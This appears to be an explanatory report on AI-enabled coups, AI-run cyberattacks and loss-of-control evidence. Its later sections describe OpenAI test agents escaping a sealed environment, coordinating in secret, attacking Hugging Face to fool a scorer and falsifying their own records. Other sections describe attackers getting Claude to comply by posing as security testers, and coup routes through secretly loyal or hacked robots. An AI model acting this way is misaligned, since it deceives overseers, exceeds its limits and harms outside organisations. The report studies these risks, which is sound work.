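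The arithmetic is right, but the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. About 20 million people, counted as full-time workers, do research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a fifth of that number, and the high estimate is nearly 2,000 times that number. Davidson and colleagues say AI could exceed the labour the whole world now puts into military research, hacking and strategy "by orders of magnitude". That is true of the upper part of the range but probably not of the bottom. They consider the upper part more likely, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain.

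Several assumptions push the estimate up. The company would have to use every chip to run workers, leaving none to train new models or serve paying customers. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100 million of them would need up to 70 gigawatts, about the output of 70 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more with the same power, however. The most important assumption is that AI will need no more computation than a brain to do the same work, which nobody can check until such AI exists.

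Running AI copies faster does not increase the total amount of thinking they can do. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does a month of human thinking in a day, but it uses ten times as much computing power as a copy running at human speed, so only a tenth as many can run. The estimate also covers only mental work. Four million AI strategists could not have carried anyone out of the National Assembly. A plotter would need robots for that, and somebody would have to build them. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but they acknowledge that no robot can yet match people at all physical tasks.

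### Taking over the state's machines

The most direct route to power is to command robots that the army already owns. A head of state could do this with robots that are openly loyal, and an AI company's chief executive with robots that are secretly loyal. Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalty in 10% of an army's robots would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This applies Singh's logic to machines. Robots designed to stay out of politics would therefore not necessarily protect a government.

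A plotter who has no influence over how the army's robots are built could try to hack them instead. Exclusive access to AI that is very good at finding software flaws could let the plotter take control of some machines and disable others. The attack would have to hit many systems at about the same time, and work before their operators cut the power or the radio link. It would be far easier if all the robots ran the same software. A country whose soldiers are mostly human is largely safe from this kind of attack, although false orders and broken communications could still confuse its troops.

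AI could also help with a traditional coup or a gradual takeover by a sitting leader, for instance by planning political strategy, writing propaganda and finding weaknesses in a constitution. This help doesn't require robots, so it could become possible sooner. But the plotter would still depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse.

### Building a private force behind an ordinary factory

A company could try to build its own military force. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI could design new weapons without human researchers who might report the project. They also warn that an automated factory for general-purpose drones and robots might switch quickly and discreetly to making military ones. Such a factory would hide the plan well, because its civilian business would be real and inspectors who visited before the switch would find nothing wrong.

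The number of machines would not necessarily give the plot away. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, or perhaps a few thousand soldiers, and a few thousand robots could be a normal order for a large manufacturer. Other parts of the project would be harder to explain:

- **Purchases.** A robot maker has good reason to buy motors, batteries and cameras, but not ammunition, explosives or military sensors. It would have to get these through intermediaries or make them itself, and a chemical or munitions plant attracts inspectors of its own.
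- **Buildings and power.** Builders, electricity companies and local planners would all know about a large new plant. They would not know its purpose, but they could notice that it was much bigger than its sales required.
- **Testing.** Weapons need firing trials, which are loud and need a lot of land. Satellites can photograph a test range, and neighbours can complain, as they did about the smells from Aum Shinrikyo's compound.
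- **Staff.** Even a highly automated plant needs some people to repair machines, drive lorries and keep accounts. Any of them could ask why finished robots never reach a customer.
- **Money.** Auditors, investors and tax officials would expect income from what the factory made. A private owner with large profits from other businesses could hide a loss more easily than a listed company could.

Operation Spiderweb is a partial precedent, since a fake haulage business moved 150 drones through Russia and was not caught in time. But that operation only had to damage parked aircraft once, while a coup force has to hold a capital city. Employing fewer people would also do little to hide deliveries of explosives.

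A private force would also face a political difficulty. Singh's plotters succeed because other soldiers believe that the army has changed sides. A company's robots in the streets would look like an attack on the army, and soldiers who would hesitate to shoot at their comrades would not hesitate to shoot at machines. The company would therefore need weapons good enough to defeat the army, or some way to keep it from acting. This makes the private army the least convincing route, unless its owner also has the enormous technological lead that Davidson and colleagues describe.

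### Objections and replies

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary AI does not exist, but reply that many researchers and company leaders thought in 2025 that it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Safeguards have to be in place before then, because a leader who already has such AI can block them. But Davidson and colleagues also cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for human-level AI fell between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition. Even after such AI arrived, an army would need time to replace its soldiers. This uncertainty is a good reason to adopt safeguards early if they are easy to adopt, such as a rule that AI must not help with a coup, but a weaker reason to adopt burdensome ones.

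Rivals might also stop a plotter. If several companies, parties and government agencies have similar AI, each can use it to watch and resist the others. Davidson and colleagues accept this, which is why their argument depends so heavily on exclusive access. Their own evidence about exclusive access is mixed. Each year, training the most advanced models becomes about 2.5 times as expensive, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability falls to a third, so competitors can often catch up within a year or two. More than 20 groups have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. As long as that continues, a company would struggle to keep a decisive lead unless automated research has as large an effect as Davidson expects. Rivals also have to act in time, and in Singh's account most people wait to see who is winning.

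Another objection is that a misaligned AI could help somebody seize a country and then take it for itself. The plotter would struggle to prevent this, because most people who could supervise the AI would oppose the coup. A cautious plotter might therefore give up the idea. Davidson and colleagues reply that this deters only people who can see the misalignment. Someone who believed that the AI was loyal would go ahead, and the public would lose its government whether or not that belief was correct.

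The plotter's allies have a stronger reason to refuse. In an ordinary coup, the leader has to reward the generals and officials who helped because he still needs them. After an AI-enabled coup, he could replace them as well. A general who understood this would be foolish to help. Davidson and colleagues hope this risk will lead even powerful people to support safeguards.

### Proposed safeguards

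Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, secret loyalties or attempts to bypass security. Such rules are hard to apply in a crisis like South Korea's, when people disagree about what is lawful. If the AI defers to the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person gains too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the rules, it might act on a loophole nobody foresaw. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing systems in advance on a huge number of strange and disputed cases, which would help but can't cover every case.

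Other measures would make it harder for insiders to tamper with a model. Different teams could control different stages of training, and several people could review every change to the code. A company can also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies in several places, so that it can detect whether anyone later alters or swaps the model. This does not help if the model was already disloyal when the company took the fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne also propose checking where training data came from, testing the model's behaviour and internal workings, and monitoring what it does in use. They consider all of these methods underdeveloped.

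Davidson and colleagues propose that armies let no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Armies could route orders to large groups of robots through many junior officers, or require several people to approve them. This would preserve some of people's ability to refuse orders, which mattered in Seoul. They also suggest buying from several suppliers, fitting robots with an off-switch that does not depend on the AI, and perhaps forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens. The last two measures have weaknesses in a case like Davidson's 10% example. A plotter who controlled the off-switches could immobilise the loyal robots, and robots forbidden to fire on citizens could not stop a plotter's human troops.

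Davidson and colleagues also propose that companies tell employees, legislators from all major parties and outside auditors what their best models can do and who is using them. Access to dangerous abilities would go to several trusted groups, never to one person. A government could abuse these measures by appointing its own supporters as overseers and calling it protection against a coup. Requiring overseers from opposing parties makes that harder. The measures would also cost money and slow research, so companies may not adopt them without pressure from governments, and some government leaders are themselves potential plotters.

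### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who should set such rules. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Department of Defense but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of military contractors' work. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

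The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military decisions, perhaps in an emergency. Voters can remove a government, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but none of them chose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also said current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepted other military uses, including partly autonomous weapons.

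Neither side said the dispute was about a coup, but both of the contested uses appear in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios. Their argument partly supports each side. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would make a ruler less dependent on people who can refuse orders, so a supplier's refusal to allow these uses is a useful check. But the heads of AI companies could also plot a coup, and a chief executive who can dictate what an army's AI will do has dangerous power. Davidson and colleagues recommend contracts that give the company and the government each a veto over especially dangerous uses, but the department would not accept such a veto from Anthropic.

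The department could also turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline and said that it contained similar limits. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for any one company to corrupt an army's AI, but it also lets a government more easily replace a company that refuses its demands.

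## Two intrusions carried out by AI: one ordered by people, one not

The coup scenarios depend on AI that can act for its owner with few human helpers. Hacking is one field in which AI already does much of the work. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a spy group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and says nobody ordered the attack.

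### Spies who posed as security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group the company calls GTG-1002 on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, more cautiously reports a "likely China nexus".

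The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. Companies pay for such tests, and testers use many of the same tools as criminals. The operators also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually, such as checking whether a password worked. They got the benefit of civilian cover without registering a company or renting an office, because they only had to convince Claude. The pretence worked for a while, but the attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems.

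Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It explored networks, wrote attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. At its busiest it carried out several operations a second, far faster than a person could type. People kept four kinds of decision for themselves:

- which organisations to attack
- when to move from exploring a network to breaking into it
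- whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network
- which data to take and keep

These decisions took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is about 3–5%, well below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. These percentages depend on what one counts, and they don't measure how important the decisions were, since a person can choose the crime while doing almost none of the work.

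Some outside security researchers complained that the report contained none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. They also doubted that attackers could get such reliable work out of a model that often frustrates honest users. Anthropic's own account partly supports them on reliability. Claude reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and its main technical contribution was the software that connected them to Claude.

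These objections are a good reason to treat the 80–90% figure as a rough estimate. They do not raise doubts about who wanted the attack, because neither Anthropic nor its critics suggest that Claude chose the victims.

### Automation with fewer approvals

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen state groups, criminals and lone individuals use the same method. Its threat report describes GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard through public reporting. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

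GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole the complete development software for one drone's vision system and spent several days working out the system's design and suppliers. To reach some people indirectly, it broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Guests had no reason to suspect a hotel's network, so the hotels unknowingly provided cover for the operation.

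AI agents also took over a task that used to take spies a lot of work. They monitored whether security products had begun to detect the actor's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator mostly adjusted the instructions for these routines. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

Google's threat analysts found a case with even less supervision. In September 2026 they had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Their next report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), appeared on 16 November. By then they had, for the first time, seen attackers find and exploit software flaws with no person involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent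 writing and launching exploits* (2026).

The analysts learned of this from an unprotected server that ran a program called exploit_agent. The program used several AI models to study security updates for popular web software, work out which flaws the updates fixed, and write and launch attacks on those flaws. One of its files contained comments in Russian, including one that described the access keys for the AI models as keys for an "auto-exploitation" pilot. Data on the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

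So somebody had built the program, given it a purpose and probably chosen the kind of victim, but no person approved the individual attacks. This is misuse, as GTG-1002's campaign was, even though the person responsible may not have been watching when a particular website was attacked.

Google expects exploit_agent to be followed by sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. For now, the attackers' tools are fast but leave many traces. Several are open-source programs for security testing. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Because honest testers also use such programs, finding one on a computer proves little about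 its owner's intentions.

### How OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew which systems the intruder had entered and which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, but not which AI model had carried out the attack or who was running it. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safety rules or used an open-weight model without such rules. It reported the intrusion to the police.

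Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as a sign that AI was moving from assisting with hacking to leading it. From the evidence available that week, almost anyone would have assumed that a criminal or a spy was behind it. The records on Hugging Face's computers showed what the agents had done there, but not what anyone had told them to do.

OpenAI had that information but took several days to make the connection. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual use of login credentials on its research systems. Investigators traced this to AI agents the company was testing, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its responsibility the next day. By then, Hugging Face's staff had detected and stopped the activity on their own systems, according to OpenAI (2026).

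The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. People had told the agents to hack practice targets in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the result "dangerous actions that no human directed".

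The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI recorded, supports this account. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered the goal anyway. Another was reluctant to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". A model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it acts, but agents following a person's secret order would hardly have needed to ask one another for permission.

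### What the agents were trying to achieve

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

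In its first announcement, OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded instead that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the record, so the attack did not help the agents cheat.

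OpenAI later reported that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The company concluded that agents that are rewarded for results and rarely give up will try increasingly risky methods when stuck.

Neither explanation of the motive involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its later analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). METR's explanation is more worrying than OpenAI's first one because an agent that works out how to deceive the scorer is learning to defeat the people who check its work, rather than just stealing the answers to one test. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found that they succeeded,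 on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

METR's numbers are approximate because its investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not confirm everything in OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication.

### Other tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The tests involved Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse but kept their safety training. Anthropic began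 the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured and that the breaches went back to April, so the earliest could have gone unnoticed for about three months.

Misconfiguration makes these cases harder to interpret than the Hugging Face breach. A model that is told to attack the computers in a test, but not that some of them are real, may just be following its instructions. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 incidents of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, including defying what users wanted, escaping from tests and making up results. Not all of these are serious breaches, because inventing a test result is a much smaller problem than entering another company's network.

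### Three questions for classifying an incident

Three questions separate most of these cases:

1. Did a person want the harm?
2. Did the system do as it was told?
3. Could its operators stop it?

A case is misuse if a person deliberately used the system to cause the harm, however much of the work the AI did. If the system departed from its instructions, the cause may be misalignment or an ordinary mistake. If it also went beyond the limits its operators had set and they could not reliably stop it, they had lost control. The table applies the questions to the two intrusions and to two hypothetical cases.

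| Case | Did a person want the harm? | Did the system do as it was told? | Could its operators stop it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Mostly, though it reported false successes | Yes; they approved each main stage | Misuse |
| Hugging Face breach | No, on the published evidence | No; its assigned target was practice software | Not reliably until they understood what was happening | Misalignment and a temporary loss of control |
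| A person orders an AI to escape everyone's control | Yes | Yes | No, if the escape succeeds | Misuse and loss of control |
| An attacker's AI exceeds its orders | Yes, but not all of it | Only up to a point | Depends on the attacker's safeguards | Misuse and probably misalignment; also loss of control if the attacker cannot stop it |

Whether OpenAI could stop its agents is the hardest question to answer. It had the power to end the incident throughout, but for nearly eight weeks it did not know enough to do so. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. In early July, after the agents caused a system to fail, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system. The agents were back online by 8 July, and OpenAI did not begin shutting down the test until 19 July. It then stopped the runs and locked away the research model.

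This report counts the Hugging Face breach as loss of control because the first attempt to correct the problem failed. It would not count under a definition that requires there to be no clear way to regain control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a scale with three degrees. A deviation does little harm and is easy to end, a bounded loss does serious harm but is easy to end, and a strict loss does serious harm and is hard to end. The breach falls between a deviation and a bounded loss.

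When someone orders an AI system to escape, the system does what that person asked, but everyone else loses control of it. An obedient system can therefore be as hard to stop as a disobedient one. The person who gave the order may also regret it and find that the system no longer takes instructions.

Of the hypothetical cases, the attacker whose AI goes too far is the most likely, since attackers already use agents with little supervision. Suppose a thief tells an agent to copy a company's customer list, and the agent also shuts down a hospital's computers because they share a network with the company. The theft is misuse. The thief did not want the damage to the hospital, but is still to blame for sending an unreliable agent into other people's systems. Anthropic reports nothing like this from GTG-1002. Claude departed from its instructions there by falsely claiming success, which made the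 attack less effective.

### Where the questions give poor answers

The questions handle negligence poorly, because a developer that takes every reasonable precaution would get the same answers as one that ignores repeated warnings, as long as neither wanted harm.

OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the system failure in July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI also was not running its software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company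 had tested the sealed environment, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. He accused the company of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. OpenAI rejected the allegations. A useful fourth question would be whether the operators should have foreseen and prevented the harm. Answering it requires a standard of reasonable care for testing AI agents, which has little precedent.

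A person who ordered an attack could also falsely claim that the AI acted alone. The best evidence against this claim is the instructions the attacker gave the AI. The provider of a hosted model may have a record of them, but an attacker who ran an open-weight model may have the only copy and could easily delete it. Hugging Face had thousands of records of the intruder's actions but still could not tell whether they came from a runaway test or a criminal attack.

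OpenAI's claim that nobody ordered the breach is more believable than a bare denial because outsiders read the agents' transcripts. The claim is also supported by the fact that the agents were looking for information OpenAI already had, namely how it scored its own test. A government's claim that its "research agent" had accidentally stolen a rival's missile designs would be much harder to believe.

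A developer whose agents had escaped could also tell the opposite lie, by saying nothing and letting the victim keep looking for a human hacker. Hugging Face's disclosure had left open who was running the agents, so OpenAI might have avoided discovery for a time if it had stayed silent.

The second question can also be hard to answer, because instructions are often incomplete or dishonest. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to obey by lying about the purpose of the work. Some OpenAI agents followed orders from other agents, which had no authority to give them. The question should therefore be about what people with authority over the system told it to do, and a classification should also record whether they deceived it.

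### Whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger

People drew different conclusions from the same events in 2026 about which risk deserves more attention. Gizmodo warned against concentrating on "mindless, reward-hacking bots" when AI tools have been so helpful to human hackers. The documented cases support this view for now. Google's and Anthropic's reports describe misuse involving several governments and many criminals, with victims ranging from ministries to the customers of ordinary software companies. Known breaches by agents acting without orders are fewer and have mostly come from tests.

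Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, takes the other side. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot that might be the last one. She worries about what more capable agents could do. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had organised themselves, divided up the work and attacked an outside company to score well on a test. Attackers also have to find, pay for and direct their agents, while a developer may launch tens of thousands at once for a routine test.

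For a company under attack, the distinction may matter little at first. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were what was new about the breach, whether the operator was a person or a model. The same immediate defences apply in both cases, such as isolating systems that run untrusted code and limiting what each password can open. The distinction matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to arrest a person, ban a customer or retrain a model.

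Each risk probably also makes the other worse. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Attackers often replace such software with their own and have no interest in safety instructions, so they may be using AI in the conditions where it is least likely to stay within its orders. This is an inference from one company's test, and criminals have a reason to keep their agents under control, since a reckless agent is easier to catch. But a careless attacker's AI could still do things that nobody intended. At the extreme, an AI that helped someone seize power in a coup could then take that power for itself.

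Runaway agents can help criminals. Some of OpenAI's agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone could have taken it. OpenAI also warns that others may deliberately use similar abilities once they become widely available.

Measures against misuse can interfere with the response to an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued that making models more obedient can also make them more useful to criminals. A developer that prepares for only one of the two risks, misuse or loss of control, may therefore increase the other.

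### What the October 2026 review found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined how good the experimental evidence for loss of control is. It covered 19 studies and eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control:

| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Agency: pursuing goals through plans and actions | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning an aim that matches the intended one only in training | Weakly plausible |
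| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the way a system is scored | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |
| Situational awareness: knowing facts about itself and its circumstances | Weakly implausible |

Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and would apply outside the experiment. They marked each aspect reasonable, doubtful or insufficient. A study's finding counted as speculative if any aspect was insufficient, and as weak if most were doubtful. The review then combined the findings for each property, taking into account whether they supported or contradicted it.

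Its overall judgement that loss of control is "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability, since a danger could be likely but poorly studied. No study was strong enough to establish that any of the properties was present, and the only one that met the standard for a strong finding provided evidence against situational awareness. The most common weakness was that experiments took place in artificial settings, which is hard to avoid because nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to see what it does.

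The review also acknowledges that studies with striking results attract more attention and were therefore more likely to be included. This should have made the case for loss of control look stronger than it is, yet the judgement was still only "weakly plausible". On the other hand, the review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, and its search for studies ended that August.

The review found that experiments had not confirmed whether reward hacking arises under natural conditions. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 provides some of the missing evidence, because agents engaged in reward hacking without anyone trying to produce it and went as far as attacking a real company. They also tried to falsify their own records, which is evidence of deception outside an experiment built to study it. The breach should raise confidence that AI systems are prone to both reward hacking and deception,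 although it began in an unusual test with safeguards switched off and many impossible tasks.

It is weaker evidence for the kind of loss of control described as most worrying in the review, in which a system seeks power and resists correction. The agents collected passwords and access beyond their own tasks, but METR found that they were mainly trying to get a better score. The published accounts do not describe them resisting OpenAI's shutdown.

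The review leaves out passive loss of control and does not compare loss of control with misuse, though it notes that persuasion and autonomous replication matter for both. A system that can copy itself to new computers is harder for its developer to shut down and more useful to a criminal who wants to stay online after a ban.

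## How the cases came to light and how far the evidence can be trusted

Outside reviewers read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, but for most of the other cases nobody outside one company has examined the equivalent records. The table compares the main cases by how people discovered them and what happened next.

| Actor | Form of cover | What AI added | Who discovered it | Main evidence | What ended it |
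|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service (Spiderweb) | Haulage business, hired drivers | Flight after signal loss, by Ukraine's account | Ukraine announced it | Ukrainian statements, satellite images, Russian case file | The drones struck |
| Missile cell in Yemen | Customer accounts, hidden purpose | Guidance software | Anthropic | Customers' requests | Ban; offline tools survived |
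| Russian drone team | Freelancers' accounts | Swarm software | Anthropic | Customers' requests | Ban |
| Two weapons developers in China | In one case, a claim to be a US manufacturer | Proposal documents; planning software | Anthropic | Customers' requests | Ban |
| Moscow procurement manager | Intermediaries in China and Hong Kong | Purchasing paperwork | Anthropic | Requests and internal briefings | Ban |
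| Platform for life scientists | Reseller | Help with research and writing | Anthropic | Requests and the platform's code | Ban; operator back within days |
| Hao Global | Shell company | Nothing known | US investigators | Guilty pleas | Prosecution |
| Malian consultant | Contractor's account | Most of the engineering | Anthropic | Customer's requests | Ban; platform kept running |
| Unit 8200 | Cloud account with undisclosed contents | Translation, perhaps other analysis | Journalists | Leaked documents, anonymous sources, partial confirmation by Microsoft | Microsoft cut some services; data reportedly moved |
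| North Korean IT workers | False identities, laptop farms | Applications, English, programming | US investigators; Anthropic for the AI use | Court records; customers' requests | Prison for some helpers; scheme continues |
| Dating-app studio | Apps advertised as fully human | Millions of messages | Anthropic | Customer's requests | Ban |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Victims' stolen keys | Speed and breadth | Anthropic | Attackers' requests | Ban |
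| Aum Shinrikyo | Front companies | Nothing | Japanese police | Court records, interviews with prisoners | Arrests after the Tokyo attack |
| GTG-1002 | Pose as security testers | An estimated 80–90% of the tactical work | Anthropic | Attackers' requests | Ban |
| OpenAI's test agents | None | The attack itself | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Both companies' records, outside review | OpenAI stopped the test |

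### Who exposes which kind of cover

Anthropic found nine of these 15 cases. That partly reflects its habit of publishing them, and partly what each kind of investigator can see. An AI provider sees what a customer asks for but learns much less about who owns the customer's company. The weapons-software cases may therefore have involved front companies that Anthropic could not recognise.

Elsewhere in its September 2026 report, Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service for American models. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own, and disclosed no link to MiniMax.

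Prosecutors usually expose covers that involve goods or money, because shipping chips and paying salaries require paperwork and bank accounts. Journalists depend more on insiders with doubts. The Unit 8200 story came from people who had worked on or near the project.

Some actors expose themselves, either deliberately, as Ukraine did after the attack, or through carelessness. People running propaganda for three Iranian state bodies used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations, but repeatedly revealed them in conversations with Claude, along with their institutions and roles. Google learned about exploit_agent because the operator left a server unprotected. Careful operators make fewer such mistakes, so published cases probably make concealed users of AI look more careless than they are.

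### What a provider can and cannot know

Providers read conversations that no court or journalist has seen. Anthropic knows about the Yemeni rocket test because the cell came back to ask what had gone wrong. A provider may also see a plan very early. Social networks can detect a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic says it may see one "while the operation is still being built", according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story.

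The published cases are a selection, however. Anthropic's September report has 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, which reflects what its investigators found notable rather than how common each kind of misuse is. The report gives no rate of misuse and no estimate of how many bans were mistakes.

Providers cannot see how people use models that run on their own computers, such as the one used to write dossiers in Mali. Providers can also have gaps in what they see on hosted services, such as the no-data channel that the life scientists' platform used. Honest businesses use the same channel to protect confidential work.

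Identifying the person behind a request can be just as hard, because some people use Claude without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, like Moonshot, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including requests from an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

Anthropic sometimes states how confident it is in such judgements. It has high confidence that two Iranian surveillance units were associated with paramilitary security bodies, but low confidence that a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Both judgements appear in the same report, and a summary that omits the confidence levels makes them sound equally certain.

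The company benefits if readers think its models are powerful and its safeguards are good. Its admissions of failure are therefore the most believable parts of its reports. For example, it admits that in one case linked to Chinese local security bodies, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

### Criticism of Anthropic's disclosures

Security specialists criticized the November 2025 report on GTG-1002. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, was among those who complained that the report left out the technical traces known as indicators of compromise. He also said the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human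 work*.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. But she pointed out that readers still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, or how often people had to step in.

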